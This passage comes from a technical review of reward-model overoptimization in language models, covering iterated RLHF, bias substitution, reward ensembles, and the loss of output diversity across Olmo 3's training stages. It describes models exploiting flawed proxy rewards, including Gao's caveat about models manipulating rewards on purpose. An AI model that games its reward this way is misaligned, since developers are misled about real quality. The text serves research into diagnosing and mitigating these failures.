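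Most self-training loops use the same reward in every round, so each round moves the model further along one of these curves. The table applies the best-of-n formula to repeated rounds of best-of-4, with made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25. Gains are in standard deviations of gold reward.

| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent single round | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best of 4 | 0.64 |
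| 2 | Best of 16 | 0.90 |
| 3 | Best of 64 | 0.99 |
| 4 | Best of 256 | 1.00 |
| 5 | Best of 1,024 | 0.95 |
| 8 | Best of 65,536 | 0.65 |

After eight rounds, the outputs are about as good as they were after the first, although the proxy's scores have risen every round. A developer who looked only at those scores would think the outputs were steadily improving.

Normally distributed error unrelated to quality would never cause such a fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to outputs unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy keeps rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

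They also found that a 6-billion-parameter model gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one but overoptimized about as much. Penalizing KL divergence had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-n did for the same gain, so a KL divergence that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other.

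The same rise and fall occurs with rubric rewards, a newer kind of reward that scores an answer against a list of criteria. In a medical test in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. In a science test, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

Training the proxy on more comparisons raises the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit on the gain in gold reward for a simplified model with normally distributed rewards:

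gain ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of gold rewards, K the KL divergence allowed, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all possible outputs that suit a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs, and the developer learns nothing about the others. The best of 2M normal draws is only about √(2·log 2M) standard deviations above average. With p = 1 and no limit on K, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the maximum gain from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations.

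Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The peak gold reward grew in line with √log M, though log M fit about equally well for the smallest proxy. Their proof assumes that the developer chooses the comparisons before knowing which outputs are good. They leave open what happens when a developer keeps collecting comparisons as the model improves.

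### Retraining the reward between rounds

In iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer collects new preferences on the latest model's outputs, trains a new reward model and then trains the language model again. Gao and colleagues calculated what this should achieve if α and β stay the same. When k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the total gain is

k·(d/k)·(α − β·log(d/k)) = d·(α − β·log d + β·log k)

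Retraining over k rounds adds β·d·log k, where d is the total distance, so it offsets some of the loss that β describes but doesn't change α. Each further round adds less. At a fixed total distance, the second round adds 0.69·β·d and the fourth adds only 0.29·β·d.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran such a loop for four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They trained a 410-million-parameter language model against proxy reward models with 70 or 160 million parameters, and used a 7-billion-parameter model as the gold reward. In each round, the latest language model generated two answers to each of 1,000 instructions. They used the gold reward to pick the better answer, trained a new proxy on these choices, and then trained the language model with 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning. They ran nearly every version with eight random seeds.

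In the first round, the gold score turned negative once KL divergence passed about 200. With the best settings, the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, and the gold score at any given KL divergence rose. Gains mostly flattened after three rounds, and every version still showed a little overoptimization after four.

| What Wolf and colleagues varied | Options | Result |
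|---|---|---|
| Preferences used to train the new proxy | All rounds pooled; a sample from all rounds, the size of one round; latest round only | Pooling worked best, and the sample did slightly better than the latest round |
| Reward used for training | Newest proxy; average or minimum of all proxies' scores; one proxy with averaged weights | Little difference with small proxies; with larger ones, the average and the minimum came close to pooling the data |
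| Starting point of each round | Original model; a blend of the previous round's start and end; previous round's model | The original model was most reliable, the blend improved steadily but stayed behind, and the previous model often failed |

When each round continued from the previous model, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, meaning the model's outputs had become less random. If a model gives nearly the same answer every time, training has few alternatives to reinforce, so narrowing can make a mistake harder to undo even after the developer corrects the reward.

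Gao and colleagues' formula assumes that each round covers only part of the distance, but Wolf and colleagues let each round run long enough to overoptimize, so this failure doesn't refute the formula. Continuing from the previous model might work better with early stopping.

Combining proxies had looked more promising in a single round. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five proxies on the same preferences with different random seeds and used the lowest of the five scores. This prevented overoptimization in best-of-n up to n = 12,500, even when they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. With flipped labels, averaging the scores did not prevent it. Preventing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also required a small KL penalty. Taking the lowest score protects against errors that only some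 of the proxies make, but all five can learn the same error from the same labels.

### Why old comparisons might help

Restriction of range is one possible explanation for why pooling works better. Suppose answers improve with length up to 300 words and then get worse. The original model writes 100 to 300 words, so the first comparisons favor longer answers, and training against a reward model fit to them pushes answers to around 500 words. In the next set of comparisons, shorter answers win. A reward model trained only on this set may score shorter answers higher at every length and push the model well below 300 words. Pooled data contain both patterns, so a flexible enough reward model can learn the best length.

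An employer makes a similar mistake when it keeps switching between two tests based on evidence from its own staff. Pooled preference data still includes weaker outputs, just as an employer's applicant records include weaker candidates. This should matter most when each round restarts from the original model, because the new reward then has to start by scoring that model's weaker outputs.

Wolf and colleagues' results support this explanation only weakly. Pooling also gave the last proxy four times as many comparisons, and they attribute the improvement to the amount of data. Sampling from all rounds kept the old variety without adding data, but it did only slightly better than using the latest round alone. Even that small difference is uncertain, because the latest-round version had four seeds instead of eight. Training on only the latest round also worked much better than not retraining,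 and it showed no sign of the swings in the length example.

The loop may also have made poor use of the old outputs. Both answers in each pair came from the same model, so the data contained no comparisons between early and late answers. A better test would hold the number of comparisons constant and pair new answers with old answers to the same prompt.

### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

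Developers also fix rewards directly. For example, they may subtract a penalty for length if a trained model's answers are too long. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution* that this can redirect training toward a different flaw. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO on a public reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting.

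With the largest penalty, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from .80 to .84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became less informative, as the chance that a correct answer came with higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Training without the penalty had left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused these changes.

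A likely reason is that caveats add length and many reward models score them lower. At 8 points per 100 tokens, a 25-token caveat loses two points, plus whatever the reward model deducts for hesitancy. But shorter answers also leave a model fewer tokens for reasoning, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the lost accuracy comes from that.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found the bias against caveats in all five reward models they tested, including the leader on a major benchmark. Every model scored wrong answers higher when they were stated plainly than when they began with an admission of uncertainty. When the correct answer began with such an admission, the models' accuracy at choosing it fell by 22.6% on average.

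They also tested for length bias by having a model expand correct solutions to math problems from about 171 words to about 477. An older reward model scored the long versions higher. Several newer ones, trained on data meant to correct this, had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one.

Fein and colleagues reduced some of these biases by editing the reward models' internal activations. They averaged the difference between activations for, say, hedged and plain answers, and removed the resulting direction from the model. This worked for length, hedging and the order of answers. It was less effective against sycophancy (favoring answers that agree with the user) and preferences for particular models' writing styles.

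A fixed test set can't show whether a repair to the reward worked. Suppose a developer adds a length penalty to the reward and uses it to train two language models, one that often writes caveats and one that never does. The penalty can remove caveats from the first model, but the second has none to remove. The reward's score on the test set is the same in both cases because the reward and the test set are the same.

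Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which holds even if the test set includes every output's true reward. They recommend running best-of-n or a short training run with at least two different starting models, then checking the new outputs for length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness. They surveyed 30 published works on reducing reward biases, and none reports enough to show that it removed one bias without strengthening another.

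### Accuracy across prompts and within one

Landesberg's judge agreed with the reference scores much better overall (.47) than among answers to the same prompt (.27). Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores, so the part of the overall correlation that comes from within prompts is only

.27 × √(.26 × .19) ≈ .06

The other .41 does not help best-of-n. The judge picked the best of four answers only 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing.

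The same confusion can make a bias seem to disappear. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published method for removing length bias and found that, with all prompts pooled, it cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from .316 to .037. But among answers to the same prompt, which are the ones best-of-n compares, the four strongest reward models favored shorter answers after the correction, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before.

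The choice of prompts used to measure a reward model's accuracy also matters. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on the prompts used in training predicted which reward model would train the best language model much better than accuracy on RewardBench2, a standard benchmark. Accuracy on RewardBench2 correlated negatively with the trained language model's performance.

Accuracy can be even lower among the best outputs. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) reports that a rubric reward agreed with the true preferences 66.2% of the time among low-reward outputs but only 40.3% among high-reward ones. Adding criteria based on comparisons between excellent answers raised agreement among high-reward outputs to as much as 49.2%. Good answers are harder to rank because they differ less, but this restriction of range alone would only lower agreement toward 50%. Agreement of 40.3% suggests either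 a real error in the rubric or many tied scores.

However, accuracy within prompts is too narrow a test for some uses. A developer who keeps the top 30% of a dataset compares answers to different prompts, so the reward also has to reflect which prompts got better answers. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) trained reward models with and without information about each prompt's average rating. Among the 1.7-billion-parameter models, the version without this information was slightly better at choosing between answers to the same prompt (76.1% against 75.3%). But human ratings of the answers it kept from the full dataset were 0.118 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4.

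They also took six existing reward models and subtracted each prompt's average score from the scores of its answers, which leaves the ranking within every prompt unchanged. The average rating of the selected answers fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points, and more of them came from prompts where all the candidates were poor. A developer might still want this adjustment, since filtering by raw scores favors easy prompts.

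Developers therefore need to test a reward on the kind of choice it will make.

### Gold rewards are models too

Gold experiments measure how far a proxy departs from another model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design therefore misses any mismatch between the gold labels and human intentions. They also warn that reward models may resemble one another. If a gold reward model shares the bias against caveats that Fein and colleagues found, growing overconfidence would register as an improvement.

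Using a panel of models reduces the effect of any one judge's quirks. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and counts a criterion as met only if all three agree that it is. The panel's members match human graders about as well as human graders match one another, but the paper still describes the panel as a stronger reference, "not ground truth." The training reward and the panel also use the same criteria, so comparing them can't reveal a criterion that rewards the wrong thing.

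Gold experiments are therefore better at showing how overoptimization develops than how severe it will be in practice. Gao and colleagues add that their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the reward deliberately, and that their formulas may fail for models that are. The TriviaQA result is stronger evidence of real harm because it is based on factual accuracy instead of a gold model's preferences.

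### When retraining exposes an error

A new reward model can correct an old one's error only if its training comparisons include outputs that differ in the relevant way. Suppose the old reward model gave an undeserved bonus for confidence. If half the original model's answers to a prompt are confident, two random answers differ in confidence half the time, so about 500 of 1,000 comparisons can show whether confidence deserves a bonus. After selection raises the share of confident answers to 95%, only about 95 comparisons pair a confident answer with an unconfident one. If every answer is confident, no comparison does, and the new reward model may keep a preference for confidence from earlier training.

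The labels must also come from a source that doesn't share the error, such as an answer key. Otherwise, more comparisons only make the reward model learn the mistake more precisely.

Developers can restore the missing contrast by labeling rejected outputs and pairing recent answers with answers from earlier models. If the language model has almost stopped writing hesitant answers, they should also restart training from an earlier version that still does, or the corrected reward will have few such answers to reinforce.

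## Diversity in released models

Controlled training loops change one part of training at a time, but most involve small models and a single kind of training. The models people use go through several kinds of training in a row, and developers seldom publish what went into each. But the Allen Institute for AI released the training data for Olmo 3, its family of open models, along with a copy of the model after every stage, so outsiders can see where diversity disappears.

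### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 of these copies, each with 7 billion parameters. One is the base model, and the other 12 were trained further in three different ways.

The reasoning version, Think, was first trained to imitate about 2.3 million worked solutions by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. It then went through direct preference optimization (DPO) on about 200,000 pairs of answers, followed by reinforcement learning. Instruct, which answers without reasoning first, went through the same three stages, but its imitation data came from more sources, including several GPT models. For RL-Zero, the developers skipped the first two stages and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

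The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt from each copy on 15 tasks, including arithmetic, programming, summaries, stories and contested social questions. They measured diversity among the answers to each prompt by unique word sequences, embedding distance, the Vendi score and how often the answers contradicted one another. They ignored the reasoning that Think writes before it answers. The table gives average embedding distance as a share of the base model's.

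| | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 38% | 62% | no such stage |
| After DPO | 34% | 39% | no such stage |
| After reinforcement learning | 38% | 34% | 93% |

Sixteen answers from the base model were equivalent to about 3.4 distinct answers by the Vendi score, compared with about 1.8 for either finished version. For stories, the score fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, although a judge model chose the finished versions' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time.

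The largest loss of diversity, 62%, came from imitating two teachers, a stage that uses no reward. Instruct's imitation stage is further evidence that the data matter. It started from the already narrowed Think model, and training on more varied sources raised diversity from 38% to 62% of the base model's level. DPO and reinforcement learning then brought Instruct down to about the same level as Think.

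These results suggest that reward selection isn't the only cause of narrowing, but it may still contribute. On grade-school word problems, Instruct's reinforcement learning stage removed 37% of the base model's diversity. Among the RL-Zero models, the one rewarded for following instructions about format kept 99% of its diversity on average, while those rewarded for passing code tests kept 88%. A reward that accepts fewer kinds of answer seems to narrow a model more.

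The 93% for RL-Zero is also weaker evidence than it looks, because reinforcement learning improved these models very little. On the word problems, the base model was right 56% of the time, the RL-Zero models 50% to 61%, Instruct 80% and Think 93%. The judge rated RL-Zero's stories no better than the base model's. Training that barely changes a model can't narrow it much, so RL-Zero doesn't show what strong selection on a reward would do.

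Reward selection also enters the imitation stage, because DeepSeek's developers trained R1, the teacher model, with reinforcement learning. If this narrowed R1's answers, a model that imitates them will inherit the narrowing, and some of the 62% would come from reward selection in R1's training.

### Removed errors and lost answers

Part of the loss in diversity is harmless because it comes from removing wrong answers. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues compared the fall in embedding distance among all answers with the fall among correct ones. If the distance fell by .20 among all answers and .12 among correct ones, for example, 60% of the loss would be narrowing among correct answers, and the rest would come from removing errors.

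| Task | Share of the loss that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following format instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics | 57–64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | Less than 10% |

The split therefore depends heavily on the task. The two figures also cover somewhat different prompts, because the second includes a prompt only if the model answered it correctly at least twice. This leaves many hard problems out of the base model's average, and nobody knows how varied the model's correct answers to them would have been.

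On the word problems, the base model's correct answers had a Vendi score (the effective number of different answers) of 1.7, compared with 1.3 to 1.6 for the finished versions. The real difference is probably larger, because Vendi scores tend to rise with the number of outputs, and the base model gave only about 8.5 correct answers per problem, compared with about 15 for Think.

Narrowing among correct answers reduces the benefit of a common way to improve accuracy, which is to sample many answers and take the most frequent one. This method helps only if different attempts make different mistakes. With 16 samples, it raised the base model's accuracy on the word problems by 24 percentage points and Think's by only 0.4, though Think had little room to improve. Two models that were each right about 49% of the time on algebra make a fairer comparison. Of these, an RL-Zero model gained 15 points,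 while Think with its reasoning switched off gained 7 and had half as much diversity among its correct answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, taking the most frequent answer made every model less accurate, because that answer was often the misconception.

### Earlier attempts to find the cause

Before studies like this one, many people blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The essay *Generative AI mode collapse* still calls the loss of creativity a side effect of learning from preferences. Much of the early discussion took place on the forum LessWrong, where the 2022 post *Mysteries of mode collapse* described odd behavior in OpenAI's text-davinci-002. When asked whether bugs are real, the model nearly always replied that there was no one answer. When asked for a random number from 0 to 100, it strongly favored 97, while an older base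 model spread its choices fairly evenly.

Raising the sampling temperature to 1.4 hardly changed the answers, and raising it to 1.9 made them incoherent. If someone edited the beginning of an answer, the model usually returned to the same ending. The post's author concluded that training had done more than make likely words more likely.

The post originally attributed the mode collapse to RLHF, but the author later added a correction saying that OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that labelers had given the top rating. The best-known early case of mode collapse therefore came from a method close to rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

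A reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The model did not settle on 97, and across four prompts the trained models' next-word predictions were not consistently more certain than the base model's. The reply argued that RLHF's KL penalty, which ordinary fine-tuning usually lacks, keeps a model close to its starting point.

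One commenter was not persuaded, because he found that text-davinci-003 wrote the same kind of greeting-card verse whatever he asked for, while text-davinci-002 could still vary its topics and forms. He pointed out that a model may word each sentence in many ways and still end every story with a wedding party. He suggested comparing whole texts by embedding distance. The person who replied had tried this, but the embeddings put similar texts far apart.

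The Olmo results support the commenter's point about measurement, because the finished versions' wording stayed varied or grew more varied while their meaning converged. O'Mahony and colleagues drew a similar distinction in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), measuring the diversity of a model's next-token predictions separately from that of its finished outputs. They found that supervised and reward-based training affected the two differently. More recently, *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* attributes semantic collapse to supervised fine-tuning on data with little variety, and reports that the problem gets worse in larger models.

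### Why released models reveal little about causes

For months, users of text-davinci-002 attributed its behavior to a training method OpenAI had not used. They could see what the model did but not how OpenAI had trained it. Outsiders still cannot see how most commercial models are trained.

Published training data help, but comparisons between Olmo's stages are still observational. Each stage changed the method, the data and the starting point together, and the developers ran the stages in one order. DPO removed 23 points of diversity from Instruct and only 4 from Think. This might be because the two sets of preference pairs differed, or because Think had little diversity left to lose. Telling these explanations apart would require running the same DPO stage on both starting models.

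Released models are also a selected group. A developer that trains ten versions and finds four repetitive will probably release one of the other six. If heavy reward training made those four repetitive, the connection between reward training and narrowing will look weaker among released models than among all trained models. This is restriction of range again, and the usual correction isn't available because developers rarely publish figures for rejected versions.

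### The dispute over many attempts

Narrowing matters most if it leaves a model unable to solve problems it could solve before. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by comparing base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of technical problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version.

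A base model could reach correct answers by guessing, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model produced at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 word problems that it solved in less than 5% of attempts. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes good solutions more frequent but doesn't add new ones. Imitating a stronger teacher model did add new ones. This is compatible with the Olmo results, because imitation can narrow the answers to each problem while increasing the number of problems a model can solve.

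*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly argues that ordinary reinforcement learning can only exploit, preserve or lose what the base model already contains. According to the summary in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), Liu and colleagues argue instead that longer training extends what a model can solve and keeps it ahead of its base model.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that allows for both gains and losses. Training usually samples about eight answers per problem. If one of the eight is right, the success rate is probably near 12.5%. At that rate, at least one of 256 attempts is almost certain to be correct, so further training on the problem can't improve pass@256, but it can still concentrate the model on the solutions it already produces most often.

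Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. During training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number that the base model had solved. When the researchers trained only on problems for which none of the model's eight answers was correct, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. A fall in pass@256 therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing new.

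The fall itself is less well established than many researchers assumed. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) reexamined nine public models at the usual limits on answer length, including four that Yue and colleagues had used as evidence. He required statistical support for both an early lead and a later deficit. Only one model narrowly met this standard, and none did after he corrected for testing nine models.

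Length limits also distort the comparison, because unfinished answers count as wrong. At a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model left 30.6% of its answers unfinished, compared with 12.2% for the trained version. On the same 1,000 problems, the base model never overtook the trained one at this limit, seemed to at 16,000 tokens, and clearly did at 32,000.

Yang then used the longest limit on 1,060 new competition problems. Two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters did fall behind their base model, at somewhere between about 10 and 60 attempts. One was ProRL, from Liu and colleagues' work on prolonged training. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no reliable loss. All these models are small by current standards, so the results may not apply to the largest ones.

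The real losses came from a small share of problems. The base model solved each of two problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, ProRL solved one 105 times and the other never. Across the models, 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model could solve ended up like the second. On these problems, the trained model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer, often the base model's most common mistake. It solved only a minority of them even when started with up to 4,096 tokens of correct reasoning. Other problems that had been just as hard became several times easier.

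When training raises the success rate on some problems and lowers it on others, pass@k can fall even if average accuracy doesn't. For example, if a model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, and training raises one rate to 2% and lowers the other to zero, average pass@256 drops from 92% to just under 50%.

A developer who tracked only single-attempt accuracy would not notice this kind of narrowing. The model's average score rose even though it became fixed on wrong answers to new problems. This happened although the reward had correctly marked wrong answers as wrong during training.

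Yang also trained several models from one 1.5-billion-parameter base model and tested them with up to 4,096 attempts. All four trained with GRPO fell behind the base model at about 200 attempts and stayed behind, while one trained by supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead throughout. Because these models shared a base model, they are better evidence about cause than comparisons of public models. Outside help during training may be a remedy. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that adding a teacher's guidance on problems at the edge of a model's ability, followed by reinforcement learning, raised both pass@1 and pass@256 above the base model's.

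### Similar answers from different developers

Models can also become more like one another. Jiang and colleagues collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots and gave 100 of them to more than 70 models, 50 times each. In 79% of the model-request pairs they report in detail, the model's answers to the same request had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing a line of phone cases.

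The researchers do not identify the cause, but they mention shared training data and text from other models as possibilities. The Olmo data show how models could converge without a shared reward. Instruct learned partly from answers by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, and training another developer's model on answers from the same models would move it in the same direction.

Schaeffer and colleagues think these figures exaggerate the similarity. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers to the same request had a similarity above 0.8 even when the answers expressed different ideas. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so this effect doesn't account for all of the similarity they found.

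Schaeffer and colleagues also obtained and reexamined the original answers to the paper's main example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two groups of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver, but 90.2% of the answers used a river and only 3.3% used weaving. The rest used many other images, such as thieves. The answers were more concentrated than two equal groups would be, but they also show that the models can produce alternatives. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

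Jiang and colleagues also counted how many different models produced the 50 most similar answers to a request, but the result is hard to interpret. The average was about eight. It would be one if every model had its own distinct style and about 22 if the models were interchangeable. Eight is closer to the number expected from distinct styles, although Jiang and colleagues present it as a sign of convergence.

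The biggest gap is the lack of a comparison with people. "Time is a river" is an ancient metaphor, and a large group of human writers might also favor it. Comparing models with one another can't reveal narrowing they all share, just as comparing employers misses applicants every employer rejects. Schaeffer and colleagues began collecting human answers but left them out because they suspected AI had written most of them.

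### Stories with the same shape

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) finds that as models get larger and go through more training, their stories become closer to a typical human story but lack the variety found across human stories.

Developers have tried to prevent this with training methods designed to preserve diversity, but they mostly measure diversity by wording or embeddings. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026) examines two structural features, the emotional arc of a story and the way it opens. Both became less varied even in models trained with such methods. Stories can differ in setting, characters and vocabulary and still all begin with a description of the weather and move from grief to acceptance. The paper tentatively attributes the loss to training that amplifies preferences hidden in the reward and, if so, a diversity bonus protects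 only the kinds of variety it measures.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

The hidden preference could be for familiar text. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) summarizes, Zhang and colleagues argue that people who rate answers systematically prefer typical text, so the loss of diversity begins in the preference data and doesn't depend only on the training algorithm.

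Even a slight preference of this kind can have a large effect. Suppose two answers are equally good, but raters add a small bonus for familiarity, equal to a·log p₀(y), where p₀(y) is the starting model's probability of answer y. The target of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight β then gives the two answers the odds

p(y₁)/p(y₂) = [p₀(y₁)/p₀(y₂)]^(1 + a/β)

If the first answer was three times as common as the second, it becomes nine times as common when a equals β and about 177,000 times as common when a is ten times β. At β = 0.01, the larger increase requires a bonus of only 0.11 points of reward for the more familiar answer. MARA, the method by GX-Chen and colleagues, instead gives a bonus to rarer answers.

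On this account, selection narrows the outputs because the reward is slightly wrong. To detect the mistake, researchers would need ratings of unusual answers that are as good as familiar ones.

Jiang and colleagues collected 25 ratings for each of 750 answers and found that reward models agreed less with people when the answers were of similar quality. They concluded that reward models create differences where people see almost none. But the drop in agreement alone doesn't show that reward models are worse at judging such answers. Choosing answers of similar quality restricts the range of the ratings, which lowers the correlation even if the reward model is no less accurate. If a reward model's scores correlate .50 with human ratings overall, halving the spread of the ratings cuts the correlation to about .28.

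A preference for familiar text also can't explain all the narrowing in released models. Reinforcement learning with an answer checker reduced Instruct's diversity on word problems, even though a checker doesn't favor familiar text. The explanation applies best to DPO and RLHF, but even there the preferences used in training may come from models instead of people, as some of Instruct's did. Awuni and colleagues' results suggest, however, that judge models also favor text that is predictable to them.

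### How much prompting recovers

Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy that requires no training. The user asks for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, with the probability of each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A model can avoid repeating itself when it writes a list, whereas it generates separate samples independently of each other.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared this method with simply asking for many answers to questions that have many valid ones. With the original wording, the method's 50 answers covered 79.2% of the possibilities for Llama 8B and 68.6% for GPT-4o, while a plain request given in the same way covered 72.0% and 68.1%. With another version of the prompts, the method covered slightly more than a plain request for Llama and less for GPT-4o. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from asking for many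 answers rather than from the probabilities.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changing how a model is used can't restore the lost variety by itself. Their evidence is that on nearly every task, Think's answers were no more varied when the researchers made it answer without reasoning first, although its accuracy fell by as much as 32% on some tasks. This shows that writing out the reasoning doesn't cause the narrowing. But the researchers did not ask the model for different answers, so they did not test the kind of remedy Zhang and colleagues propose.

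Prompts can recover some variety. Even text-davinci-002 gave fairly evenly spread random numbers when the prompt imitated a Python programming session. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their metaphor request on 15 models, and all five raised diversity as measured by embeddings. The strongest rewordings, such as telling the model that it is a poet known for startling imagery, reduced the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a labeling model could classify. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and the researchers did not test whether the answers were as good.

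Stories seem harder to vary. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, several models took turns writing stories. Each saw all the earlier ones and was asked to make the next as different as possible. Each model repeated itself less, but overall diversity hardly improved, and the stories remained much more like one another than like human ones.

Some alternatives evidently survive training, but they become rare unless someone asks for them. A person who wants ten ideas may only need to ask for a list. But a developer who samples separate answers to ordinary prompts will mostly get the common ones, and the next model will learn from those.
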